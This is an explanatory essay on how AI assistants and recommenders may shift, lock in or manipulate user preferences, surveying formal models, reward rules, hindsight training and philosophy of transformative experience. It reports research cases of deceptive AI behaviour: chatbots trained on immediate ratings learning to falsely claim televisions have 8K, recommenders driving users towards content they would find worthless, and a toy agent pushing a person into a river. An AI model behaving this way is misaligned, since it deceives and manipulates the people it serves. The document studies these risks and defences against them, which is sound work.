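Most real assistants would fall between fully static and fully dynamic, with a record of the user that is updated some time after the user changes. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a mathematical model of what happens when everyone has such an assistant. The model represents values as positions on numerical scales. It is easiest to follow with just one scale, such as how much weight a person gives to free time over job security.

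- V is the user's position, and M is the position in the assistant's record of the user.
- E is the position that would serve the user best in present conditions. It moves at speed v as those conditions change.
- λ is the assistant's learning rate. At each step, the record moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user.
- α is the strength of the assistant's pull. At each step, the user moves a fraction α of the way towards the record.
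- w is the user's own learning. At each step, experience moves the user a fraction w of the way towards E.

The full model adds random exploration and the influence of friends. Without these, the changes at each step are:

change in M = λ(V − M)

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

If conditions move steadily, the user and the record eventually move at the same speed v, each some distance behind. For the record to move at speed v, λ(V − M) must equal v, so it trails the user by v/λ. The user must also move at speed v, but the record is now pulling them back by α × v/λ at each step. Their own learning has to make up for this, so w(E − V) = v + αv/λ. Dividing by w gives the user's lag:

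E − V = (α + λ)v / (λw)

With λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002, which are Tomašev and colleagues' default settings, the lags are:

| Strength of pull (α) | User's lag behind conditions | Record's lag behind conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Even without an assistant's pull, users always lag slightly behind conditions, because learning takes time. A pull of 0.5 makes that lag six times as large. A static record (λ = 0) would be worse, because even a pull of 0.1 would then make the user move only a third as fast as conditions do, and the gap would keep growing.

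In every row of the table, the record is 0.02 behind the user. A user who judges the assistant by how well it reflects their values would notice no difference between a pull of 0 and one of 0.5. In the model, the chance that people use the assistant depends only on this gap, and at the default settings it is about 99.8% in all three cases. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, in which the user and the assistant agree with each other while both fall behind. Flattery makes the trap harder to escape because it hides any gap between them.

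The lag also grows if people learn about the world through the assistant. If half of what a user learns comes from the assistant's record rather than directly from conditions, the formula gives a lag of 0.18 instead of 0.08 at a pull of 0.1.

### Sudden changes in conditions

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated sudden shocks, such as a new technology that makes old habits useless. Their standard population had 1,000 users, each with an assistant, and 60 scales of value. In one experiment, they moved the best values by 0.8 and counted the steps until average utility, the model's measure of how well people were doing, returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer when the pull was stronger.

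In a smaller experiment, Tomašev and colleagues applied a shock of 1.5 at step 30 and ran the simulation to step 150. With a pull of 0.1, users were far from the new best values at first but recovered quickly. With a pull of 0.5, users stayed far from those values and kept using their assistants heavily throughout. Tomašev and colleagues describe these users as trapped.

"Delayed" would be more accurate. The paper's appendix proves that the effects of any single shock eventually die away. At the default settings, the equations imply that users with a pull of 0.5 still have about 37% of the gap to close 120 steps after a shock, compared with about 6% for those with a pull of 0.1. A longer run would have shown the first group slowly catching up. In this model, only continuing change keeps people permanently behind. A long delay can still do serious harm, especially if another shock comes before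 people have recovered from the last.

Society may change more slowly if institutions follow what people currently value. Tomašev and colleagues model this by letting the best values, E, drift towards the population's average. Their formula implies that, if people still learn from conditions at a rate of 0.1 and institutions respond to people at the same rate, the whole society changes at half the speed of outside conditions when assistants exert no pull. This fraction falls to a third at a pull of 0.1 and a seventh at a pull of 0.5, a slowdown they call double stagnation.

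### What the model assumes

The model does not show that serving people's existing preferences makes them worse off. Its results depend largely on two assumptions. The first is that the assistant pulls users towards its record of them. Tomašev and colleagues call the strength of this pull, α, "alignment strength", though they acknowledge that this is an unusual use of the term and that α could be seen as a kind of AI influence. But an assistant could book the trips and write the emails that its record suggests without making the user any more attached to their old values. Its pull would then be zero, and the user's lag would stay at 0.04, although the assistant's own choices would still be a little out of date.

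The evidence for such a pull is indirect. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems changed people's opinions, which is different from holding people to their old ones. In one of these experiments, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that short conversations with an AI system moved people away from what they already thought, weakening their belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months.

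The second assumption is that conditions determine a best set of values, so that any distance from it is a loss. Tomašev and colleagues treat this distance as a measure of how well people get on in their society, and say it is not an ethical judgement. They also accept that societies can change for the worse. If respect for human rights were eroding, the users who lagged furthest behind would be those who still held to it, and a strong pull towards the past might protect them. Their resistance would still count as a loss of utility in the model.

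The first assumption alone implies that a stronger pull makes people slower to follow changing conditions, but the second is needed to conclude that this is bad for them. Someone who rejects the second can accept all the equations and still regard the lag as stability.

### Feedback loops between a model and its users

Personal assistants each keep a record of one user, but most chatbots learn from many users and then talk to all of them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that this loop could lock a whole population into false beliefs. Its formal model concerns beliefs about a fact rather than preferences. One AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person makes their own noisy measurements, the system combines everyone's beliefs, and everyone then learns from the system.

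People go wrong in this model because they treat the system's answer as independent evidence when it already contains their own opinions. Suppose Bob tells the system that he thinks the number is 12. The system's answer moves towards 12, and Bob takes this as confirmation. He reports greater confidence, and the system passes that on to everyone else.

Let λ₁ be the weight the system gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the system's. (This λ₁ measures trust, unlike the learning rate λ in the DeepMind model.) Each trip around the loop multiplies existing confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is greater than 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while new measurements add evidence only at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh later evidence. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then settles on the truth with probability zero, whereas it does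 so with probability one if the factor is 1 or less. With 100 people, both weights need only be slightly above 0.1 for the factor to exceed 1, although they note that people tend to give less weight to a source as the group behind it grows.

Qiu and colleagues say that giving each user a personal system would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, but their formula suggests that the small ones would be much harder to create. With one person and one system, N − 1 equals 1, so the threshold is λ₁λ₂ > 1, and at least one of the two would have to trust the other's belief more than its own evidence. Some people may trust an assistant that much, but this requires far more trust than a weight of 0.1.

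They also ran a simulation in which a language model played 100 people discussing four topics from an online debating forum. In each round, the simulated people consulted an authority, also played by a language model, that had read all their opinions. On all four topics, their views converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. One topic was whether people should remember the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals by not stepping down. Views on it were divided at first, with an average near the middle of the scale, but ended at around 0.9. The researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority and gave them no fresh evidence, so we can learn little from the convergence about how real people would behave.

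Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence of the loop among real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. They reasoned that if the loop exists, variety should fall over time, and the trend should turn down when the site switches to a model version trained on newer human data. Variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version changes they could study. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures of variety declined after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

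Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. A narrower range of topics also doesn't necessarily mean that people have changed their minds. Someone might stop discussing religion with a chatbot because they now use it mainly for work.

After a system has been talking to people for a while, their recorded preferences may partly reflect its earlier answers, and no one can tell from the record alone how much. This feedback loop would be a problem for both static and dynamic alignment.

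### Whether faster updating solves the problem

One reply to the worry about lock-in is to update the record more quickly, which works well in the DeepMind model. The user's lag equals (v/w)(1 + α/λ), so the pull (α) matters only relative to the learning rate (λ). With a pull of 0.5, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the lag from 0.24 to 0.08. In simulated shocks, recovery times rose sharply when the pull was above 0.25 and the learning rate below 0.1, and faster updating again greatly reduced the delay.

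Tomašev and colleagues also tested an assistant that reduces its influence when the user is far from the best values and restores it later. If the assistant was still slow to update its record of the user's preferences, it pulled the user back towards their old values once its influence returned. Speeding up the updates at the same time largely solved this. But such an assistant would have to know how far the user is from the best values, and if it knew that, it would hardly need a record of their preferences. The researchers accept that a real system would have to rely on indirect signals.

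They also warn that rapid updating could make an assistant swing back and forth. A record that updates quickly would also pick up preferences that last only while someone is making a decision, and preferences that the system itself had produced, as in the heroin example. In Qiu and colleagues' model, giving more weight to what users say can make lock-in more likely, because it strengthens the feedback loop in which users hear their own opinions repeated back as confirmation.

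Faster updating also makes self-binding harder. If the record changes as soon as Alice asks for a burger, her earlier instruction can't protect her. She could mark that instruction as binding for a year and let the assistant update everything else. But if she thinks it over and asks to cancel the instruction before the year ends, the assistant still has to decide whether to follow it or her new request.

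## The view that AI should serve the preferences a user will have later

If Alice asks to cancel her instruction after living under it for six months, she knows things she could not have known when she gave it: how much she misses eating out, whether her health has improved and how it feels when her assistant refuses her. On the view that AI should serve later preferences, the assistant should follow this better-informed judgement and, where it can, act on it in advance.

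People often make decisions by considering what they will prefer later. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) describes deciding whether to work on a paper or go to the cinema, and realising that she would be glad the next day if she worked. Someone choosing between a well-paid job with eighty-hour weeks and one that leaves time for their family can imagine looking back on each. People who reason this way treat their later self as the better judge because that self will have seen the results.

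The later self also has to live with those results. A person who saves nothing at thirty enjoys the extra money then but has too little at seventy. Judging that choice only by the thirty-year-old's preferences ignores what the seventy-year-old wants, just as judging by Derek's earlier preferences ignored his misery as a poet.

### Scoring everything by the final preferences

In the changing-reward model, Carroll and colleagues express this view as final reward:

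U_FR = Σ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1

Here θ_H is the person's condition after the last step. The formula is the same as initial reward, except that the person as they are at the end, rather than at the start, scores every step.

Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles this rule. People compare responses after reading them, and by then the chatbot may have flattered them or hidden something from them. Carroll and colleagues warn that final reward gives a system even more freedom to influence people than real-time reward does, because the person's earlier judgements don't count.

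In Bob's case, under real-time reward, the original Bob scores the first conspiracy theory at −100, so converting him yields a higher total than leaving him alone only from the third step on. Under final reward, the converted Bob scores that first step too, at +100, while leaving him alone yields 10 per step. Converting him is therefore the best policy even with a planning horizon of one step, and over H steps it yields 100H, compared with 10H for leaving him alone.

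The argument that later selves live with the outcome doesn't really support final reward. Suppose a person scores each of a hundred steps at −10 while going through it, and the last step changes them so that they look back and score every step at +10. Real-time reward totals −1,000 and final reward totals +1,000. Final reward counts only the person's judgment at the end, even though they disliked nearly all of the process while living through it. The argument that later selves are better informed supports final reward more strongly, and engineers have tested a version of it.

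### Training on hindsight

When people rate a chatbot's advice at the end of a conversation, they usually have to guess how the advice will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed showing raters the consequences first, a method they called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*).

Their argument compares two ways of valuing a piece of advice. In simplified form, with s for a possible state of the world and θ for the person's preferences:

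foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s, θ)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) × U(s, θ)

U is how good the result is for the person. b(s) is the probability the person assigns to s after talking to the chatbot, while P(s) comes from a separate world model that is not given the conversation. For example, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but none on sale has it. A television with 8K would be worth 0.8 to the shopper, and one without it −1. If the chatbot makes the shopper 95% sure that a set has 8K, the set's foresight value is 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.05 × 1, or 0.71. If the world model has the correct specification, the hindsight value is −1.

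This can help even if the simulated outcome is inaccurate. The world model may make mistakes, but the chatbot's words don't affect them, so the chatbot gains nothing by overstating how well things will turn out.

Liang and colleagues trained small language models to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8. A larger language model played the customers, who compared pairs of conversations either immediately or after learning how their purchase had turned out. Each task used 10,000 such comparisons for training.

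When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose while their results got worse, eventually falling below zero. The chatbot learned to exaggerate, for instance by claiming that two televisions had 8K when neither did. When it was trained on hindsight ratings, satisfaction and results both improved, and the chatbot correctly said that no television met the requirement.

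The researchers then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of the two chatbots. Participants rated the service before and after buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
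| Average result for the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same, although one left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. The benefit of hindsight training also carried over slightly to other tasks. On a standard test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685. Hindsight training on shopping alone reduced this to 0.667, while training on immediate ratings raised it to 0.700.

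The study is good evidence that people judge advice better after seeing its results. But the researchers told each participant what to look for, and that requirement stayed the same after the purchase, so hindsight corrected a false belief about a television. The study leaves open what to do when the outcome changes what the person is looking for.

### Experiences that change what a person values

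The philosopher L. A. Paul made such cases central to her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). Friedman (2015) quotes her two definitions in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*. An epistemic transformation happens when a new kind of experience teaches a person something they could not have learned without it. A personal transformation happens when an experience changes a person's point of view enough to alter their core preferences or how they experience being themselves. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is probably only epistemically transformative. Becoming a parent is Paul's main example of an experience that is transformative in both ways.

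Her argument concerns the standard method of rational choice. A person lists the possible outcomes of an action A, estimates the probability and value of each, and works out the expected value:

EV(A) = Σ p(o | A) × v(o), summed over the outcomes o

Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, explains why Paul thinks this fails. Part of an outcome's value is what it is like to live through it, which Paul calls its subjective value. Assessing that value requires imagining the experience, and she holds that nobody can imagine a kind of experience they have never had. So on her view, someone without children can't assess the subjective value of being a parent. They may know about the cost and the lost sleep, but what being a parent is like could be good or bad enough to outweigh everything they know.

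A case from Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, shows a further difficulty. A man without children is deciding whether to adopt. He prefers his present life, with its time for friends and volunteering, but he has talked to enough parents to expect that he would love the child and come to prefer being a parent. Some invented numbers make the problem clear:

| | Value of life without children | Value of life as a parent |
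|---|---|---|
| By his present preferences | 8 | 5 |
| By the preferences he would have as a parent | 4 | 9 |

Even if he knew all four numbers, he could not decide from them alone, because his present preferences favour staying as he is, while those he would probably have as a parent favour adopting. An assistant told to serve his later preferences has no single set to serve, because those preferences depend on whether he adopts. If he adopts, he will probably be glad he did, and if he doesn't, he may go on preferring life without children.

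Edna Ullmann-Margalit raised a related problem in 2006. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, she argued that ordinary standards of rationality don't apply to "big decisions" because these decisions are likely to change the person who makes them. Emigration is another example, and Pettigrew cites evidence that people who move to a country with different values tend to adopt some of them.

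Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know in advance. Harman argues that someone who helped to raise a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul replies that a person with enough experience of this kind has already been through the transformation. This protects her claim, but it means that parenthood is transformative for only some people. Other critics hold that people can use their experience of babysitting to imagine parenthood, or that they can learn what it is like from parents' testimony. Villiger's review also cites a meta-analysis which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones.

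These replies weaken the claim that the value of parenthood is unknowable. They do much less to resolve the conflict in the table, where the man knows all four numbers and still can't decide. Some defenders of standard decision theory say that he should use his present preferences and treat the rest as uncertainty. That gives him a definite answer, but only by rejecting the view that later preferences should decide.

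### Changes that create their own approval

Governments faced a version of this question earlier with nudges, which steer people towards an option without removing the others. For instance, a nudge might enrol employees in a pension unless they opt out. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) asks whether people should make that judgement before or after the nudge.

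Serving a user's later preferences often has the same result as serving their present ones. A heart patient who wants to take his medicine but forgets welcomes text-message reminders both before and after he gets them. But Sunstein also describes Mary, whose employer enrolls her by default in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. If the default had been an expensive plan with better cover, she would have liked that one just as much. We can use her approval to rule out a plan she would dislike, but not to choose between these two.

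In 2019 Paul and Sunstein raised a more serious objection, which Pettigrew explains. It can be set out as follows:

1. According to the test, a nudge is acceptable if the person judges afterwards that it made them better off.
2. Some nudges lead people into experiences that change what they value.
3. People who have changed judge the nudge by their new values, and may approve of it only because they have those values.
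4. The test therefore passes such a nudge even if it went against everything the person wanted beforehand.
5. Some nudges of this kind are unacceptable.
6. Approval afterwards is therefore not enough to make a nudge acceptable.

Pettigrew supports the fifth step with an example in which the government nudges the man without children into adopting. He is delighted with his child and glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test. Yet the government steered him towards a life he didn't want, knowing that he would change his mind. Pettigrew's version of the test requires giving him perfect information and removing his biases before asking him, but this would not change his answer, because his love for his child is not a mistake.

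Someone could deny the fifth step and say that there is nothing wrong with a nudge that leaves a person delighted. This is hard to accept, since it would also excuse Bob's conversion. Sunstein himself recognises the danger and compares it to the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother. He still thinks approval matters as evidence of how satisfied people are, which is compatible with the objection. If Mary hated her health plan, that would count against it.

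The problem is worse for an AI system trained on final reward than for an official checking a nudge. The official applies the test to a policy somebody has already proposed, whereas training selects for whatever behaviour scores highest. Training will therefore favour changing users in ways that lead them to approve of the change, wherever the system can find such ways.

Pettigrew argues that the test still fails if it requires a person's approval both before and after their preferences change, and proposes one that weighs the person's preferences at different times. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the original test has no unique answer for transformative experiences, because people may be happy either way. They suggest that directly comparing how well people's lives go might settle some cases, though the kinds of good involved may be hard to compare.

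### "I'll be glad I did it"

Later approval can mislead even without manipulation, as in Harman's example of a fourteen-year-old who is considering having a baby. The girl can predict that she would love the child and would not wish she had waited. It doesn't follow that she should have the baby now, and Harman takes it as clear that she should not.

Harman thinks the mother's later gladness is reasonable. The mother can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still be glad that this particular child exists, because she loves the child. At fourteen she doesn't yet have that reason, since she doesn't love anyone who would never exist if she waited. Harman makes the same argument about parents deciding whether a deaf baby should have a cochlear implant. That case is more disputed, because many deaf advocates reject her view that the parents should choose the implant.

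She states the principle behind the mistaken reasoning roughly as follows: if a person reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, without being worse informed or a worse judge by then, they should have that preference now. The fourteen-year-old is a counterexample. A matching principle for beliefs is more plausible. If a chemist knows that a reliable test will convince her tomorrow that a sample contains lead, she may as well believe it today. Beliefs should be true, and whether the sample contains lead won't change by tomorrow, but what it is reasonable to prefer can change in that time because it depends partly on whom a person loves and who they have become.

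Harman argues that the choice a person would be gladder about afterwards can be the worse one. Her example is a mother of four who is only just coping, and whose whole family would be considerably worse off with a fifth child. If she has no more children, she will be mildly glad of her prudence. If she has another, she will love the child and find the thought of life without them unbearable. She would therefore approve more strongly of the worse choice. Final reward also compares strengths of approval, which is why the converted Bob's +100 beats the original Bob's +10.

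"I'll be glad I did it" can still be a good reason in some cases. Harman was right to work on her paper, and her expected gladness was a sign that working was the better choice, though it didn't make working better. She lists several things that can spoil the inference: the later gladness may be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, grow out of love for someone, or come from no longer being able to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. She calls the list partial, and a natural addition would be approval that somebody else set out to produce, which would cover Alice's assistant.

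### Hindsight about facts and hindsight about values

The objection does not rule out relying on hindsight about facts. A shopper who returns a television after learning that it lacks 8K is applying the same standard with better information, so the third step of the argument, where new values produce the approval, doesn't apply. By Harman's reasoning about beliefs, the shopper's later view deserves trust as long as nobody has misled them in the meantime.

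The cases differ in whether the earlier person would have agreed if they had known the facts. The shopper would have, but the man without children already knows that he would probably be glad to have adopted, and still prefers not to. Liang and colleagues' experiment therefore supports judging the results of advice by the standard the person had when they asked for it. This is a narrower conclusion than that AI should serve later preferences, and it is compatible with serving initial ones.

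The same method could go wrong if developers applied it to Alice. Suppose her assistant has soothed her for six months, and a rater sees a simulation of the outcome. A rater who judges her medical results by her original aim will rate the assistant poorly, while one who sees how content she is and takes her word for it will rate it highly. Both raters have hindsight, so the developers would still have to decide which standard to apply. Choosing Alice's original standard brings back the risk of lock-in if she has changed her mind for good reasons.

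Paul's cases fall on both sides of the division. The man who adopts learns what being a parent is like, which he could not have known before, and he also comes to value different things. His later approval may partly reflect what he learned, so a defender of later preferences can say that he now knows better. In some cases this seems right, as when a person who reluctantly tries opera discovers what others hear in it. But the young mother is glad even though she believes she would have done better to wait, so being glad isn't enough to show that someone has made such a discovery. Some people also set out to acquire values they don't yet have, which philosophers call aspiration, and their consent at the start makes their later approval easier to trust.

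### Whether AI advice can help with a transformative choice

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that a system that predicted people's future preferences would not solve the problem that people can't foresee them, even if the system were unbiased and drew correct conclusions from all the available data.

The first obstacle is getting suitable data. A utility, like a temperature reading of 30, means little without knowing the scale. To use other parents' utilities, a system would need two fixed points linking their scale to the user's, and Villiger doubts that such points exist. Ratings from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked" are easier to collect, but people may use the words differently, and how much somebody likes an outcome is only part of its value. Inferring preferences from behaviour works for films but not for parenthood, because people deciding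 whether to become parents don't know which option is better for them.

A system can also make its own predictions come true, like the news recommender that makes its readers more predictable. Villiger points out that people tend to grow fonder of what they see repeatedly, so an assistant that predicted the man would enjoy parenthood, and kept telling him so, might cause him to enjoy it.

Bioethicists have proposed a more personal tool, which would use a patient's emails, posts and other records, as well as data about similar people, to predict what the patient wants. Villiger applies the idea to parenthood. If a user watches many baby videos, the system needs a generalisation to infer anything about parenthood from this, such as that people who watch more of them value parenthood more, and that generalisation comes from other people. The system could instead rely on a pattern in the user's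 own life, for instance that they have usually enjoyed the things they wrote about warmly, but that pattern isn't about parenthood. In both cases, the prediction isn't based on the user's own values about parenthood.

This matters to Paul because she wants people to make such choices from their own point of view. She would say that a choice based on the prediction cuts the user off from the values that guide the choice, which she calls epistemic alienation, and from the person they would become, which she calls metaphysical alienation. One suggestion for addressing metaphysical alienation is a "digital twin" that the user could talk to, a language model trained on the user's records and then altered to simulate the effects of parenthood. Villiger replies that the user would be talking to an imitation of a parent, and might learn more from a real parent who used to be like them.

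How convincing this is depends on whether one shares Paul's concern. Someone who only wants an accurate forecast has no reason to mind that it is based on other people's experience, just as weather forecasts and medical prognoses are based on past cases. Paul's own solution doesn't rely on forecasts. She suggests that a person can choose parenthood rationally if they want to discover what it is like, whether it turns out well or badly. Villiger's review reports three objections. If the value of discovery comes from having the experience, the person can't know that value beforehand either. If it doesn't, the unknown value of the experience could still outweigh it. Finally, Paul's suggestion doesn't help someone choosing between two transformative options, such as having a child and emigrating.

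Villiger's last argument applies even if the forecasts are perfect and the user doesn't care where they come from. Somebody still has to decide how much present preferences should count against future ones, and he says that AI can't answer this because it is a normative question. But an AI system can argue about normative questions as people do. More accurately, the question can't be answered by a forecast. An assistant that knew all four numbers in the man's table would still have to decide how much each row should count before it could recommend adopting or not adopting.

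## The view that AI should serve the preferences a user would have had without it

Serving Alice's earlier preferences can hold her to them, while serving her later ones rewards the assistant for producing them. The assistant might avoid both problems by serving her uninfluenced preferences, those she would have had if it had not acted on her. It would still follow changes that have nothing to do with AI, such as those caused by illness, new friends or growing older. If Alice would have relaxed her diet by June anyway, the assistant should help her order the burger. If she relaxed it only because the assistant soothed her, her new contentment should not count in the assistant's favour.

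The main argument for this view is that nothing an assistant does can make the standard easier to meet, because what Alice would have wanted without the assistant depends on events in which it took no part. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, credit a 2021 paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues with showing that scoring a recommender this way removes its incentive to manipulate preferences. The view also spares developers from deciding which hobbies or political opinions people ought to have, since they need only work out what would have happened without their product.

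### Two rules built on the do-nothing baseline

Carroll and colleagues give the view two formal versions in their changing-reward model. Natural shifts reward scores what actually happens by the preferences the person would probably have held at that point if the system had done nothing:

U_NS = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | do nothing) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The inner sum covers every state of mind the person might have been in at step t, and weights the judgement they would make in each state by that state's probability under the do-nothing baseline.

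Constrained real-time reward scores each step by the person's actual preferences at that step, as ordinary real-time reward does, but allows only policies that satisfy

P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | policy) = P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | do nothing)

In words, every possible course of the person's preferences must be exactly as likely with the system as without it.

Suppose that without her assistant, Alice would have a 70% chance of still wanting to eat well in June (preferences A) and a 30% chance of having decided that she was too strict (preferences B). The assistant could cancel her account with a takeaway service, which is worth +10 under A and −20 under B. Leaving the account alone is worth 0. Under natural shifts reward, cancelling is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1, so the assistant should cancel.

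Now suppose the assistant could first lecture her about her health, which would raise the chance of A to 90%. Under ordinary real-time reward, the assistant gains by lecturing her, because the expected score for cancelling rises to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = +7. Under natural shifts reward, the score stays at +1 because the weights come from the baseline, so the assistant gains nothing by lecturing her, though it is still allowed to. Constrained real-time reward forbids the lecture because it changes the 70% and 30% probabilities.

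| What the assistant does | Real-time reward | Natural shifts reward | Constrained real-time reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels whatever Alice wants | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Lectures her, then cancels | +7 | +1 | Not allowed |
| Cancels only if she holds A | +7 | +0.7 | +7 |

The constrained rule also lets the assistant respond to what Alice actually wants. If the assistant cancels only when she holds A, it earns 0.7 × 10 = +7. Natural shifts reward gives every cancellation +1 whatever she currently wants, so it favours cancelling even if she has plainly changed her mind without the assistant's help. A developer could reduce this problem by using evidence that the assistant could not have affected to update the 70%.

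However, the constraint is very demanding. Conditions of mind include beliefs, so the constraint, taken literally, would forbid an assistant from telling the traveller about the engineering works unless the traveller would have found out at the same time anyway. Excluding beliefs would solve this only if developers could separate them from preferences.

### What the two rules recommend in the earlier cases

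Natural shifts reward avoids the lock-in that initial reward can cause. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. If the system did nothing, he would return to his original outlook by the next step. His preferences as a conspiracy theorist therefore count for one step and his original ones for all the rest, so the best policy shows him one more theory and then stops.

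This view does worse with Derek, who wants to be a poet but would hate the life. Without the assistant, he would never try it, so he would still want to be a poet. The rule scores every step by that preference, so the highest-scoring policy pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Under the same rule, the assistant makes Charlie anxious about dehydration so that he reaches his original target. In the clickbait case, readers who had seen only ordinary news would still find clickbait appealing, so the recommender keeps serving it to readers who are now sick of it. In all three cases, the system is scored by the preferences of a hypothetical user who never experiences what it does.

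Constrained real-time reward rules out all of these policies because each changes the person, but it also rules out much else. In the five examples that Carroll and colleagues compare, including Diana and her personal trainer, the only policy it recommends is to do nothing, or to show ordinary news where that counts as doing nothing. They warn that it could be too cautious to be practical. Following either rule also means giving up on AI helping people develop better preferences than they would have reached by themselves.

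### Penalising preference shifts in recommender systems

Researchers tried to build systems of this kind before anyone wrote down these two rules. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) wanted companies to predict, before releasing a new recommender, how it would change its users. They trained a model to infer users' changing preferences from records of the items a recommender offered and the ones people chose, then used the model to simulate the same users with a different recommender.

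The researchers also needed a baseline. Ideally, they would have used the preferences people would develop if they knew about all the available content and could choose freely from it. Nobody can collect data on such people, so the researchers instead used the preferences people would develop with a recommender that shows random items. They then trained a recommender on the sum of three scores for the items users chose, one based on the users' actual preferences, one on their initial preferences, and one on the preferences they would have developed with the random recommender.

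The users were simulated, so the researchers could check their true preferences. These were the results for recommenders trained to plan ahead:

| Preferences used to score the chosen items | Ordinary training | Penalised training |
|---|---|---|
| Users' actual preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under the random recommender | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary recommender drove users' preferences towards a single region, where they engaged heavily with items they would otherwise have found worthless. Penalised training largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The paper calls this reduction slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree. The gains in the lower two rows are less impressive than they look, because the penalised recommender was trained on those same scores.

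A real company could not observe preferences directly, so the researchers repeated the evaluation with their learned model. In this test, the model still correctly ranked the penalised recommender as changing people less than the ordinary one. But it estimated the ordinary recommender's score by the random-recommender preferences at +2.05, when the true figure was −1.09, which would have made a harmful recommender look harmless by that measure. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues add that they designed the simulation so that a recommender planning ahead would manipulate people, and that real users' preferences probably change in more complicated ways.

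### Path-specific objectives

A recommendation can earn clicks because the reader already likes the topic, or because it makes the reader fonder of the topic and so leads to more clicks later. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed training systems only on the first kind of effect in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for it and deliberate action could easily damage it. People's preferences are a leading example. Their method rewards an action for its effects along every causal path except those that pass through the delicate part.

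To do this, the developer chooses a default action and works out how the person's preferences would have developed after it. If a is the action under consideration, ā is the default, and Z stands for the preferences that follow, then

ordinary score = U(a, Z after a)

path-specific score = U(a, Z after ā)

The action still gets credit for everything else it achieves. The default preferences can come from simulating a policy the developer trusts, from a general rule about how preferences tend to develop, or from the preferences the person has now. The last option effectively freezes the person's preferences, much as initial reward does.

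Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but somebody is standing in the way, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent trained on the path-specific score takes the long path, because its score is calculated as if the person were still standing there. When the researchers made this agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path.

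Because the method starts afresh from the person's current state at each decision, an assistant that had accidentally shifted its user's preferences would treat the shifted preferences as the new baseline. Many small accidents could add up to a large change that the score never includes. Natural shifts reward avoids this by measuring from the beginning, though its estimate of what the person would have wanted becomes less certain over time.

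The team also tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, where readers grow more interested in whatever they see. All three ways of choosing the default slowed but did not stop the drift in readers' interests. They caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed readers the same topics more often.

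Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. The method removes only incentives in the narrower sense, so the best policy may still change people as a side effect. Their own simulation lacked this stability, but they suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions. They acknowledge that stability is hard to prove.

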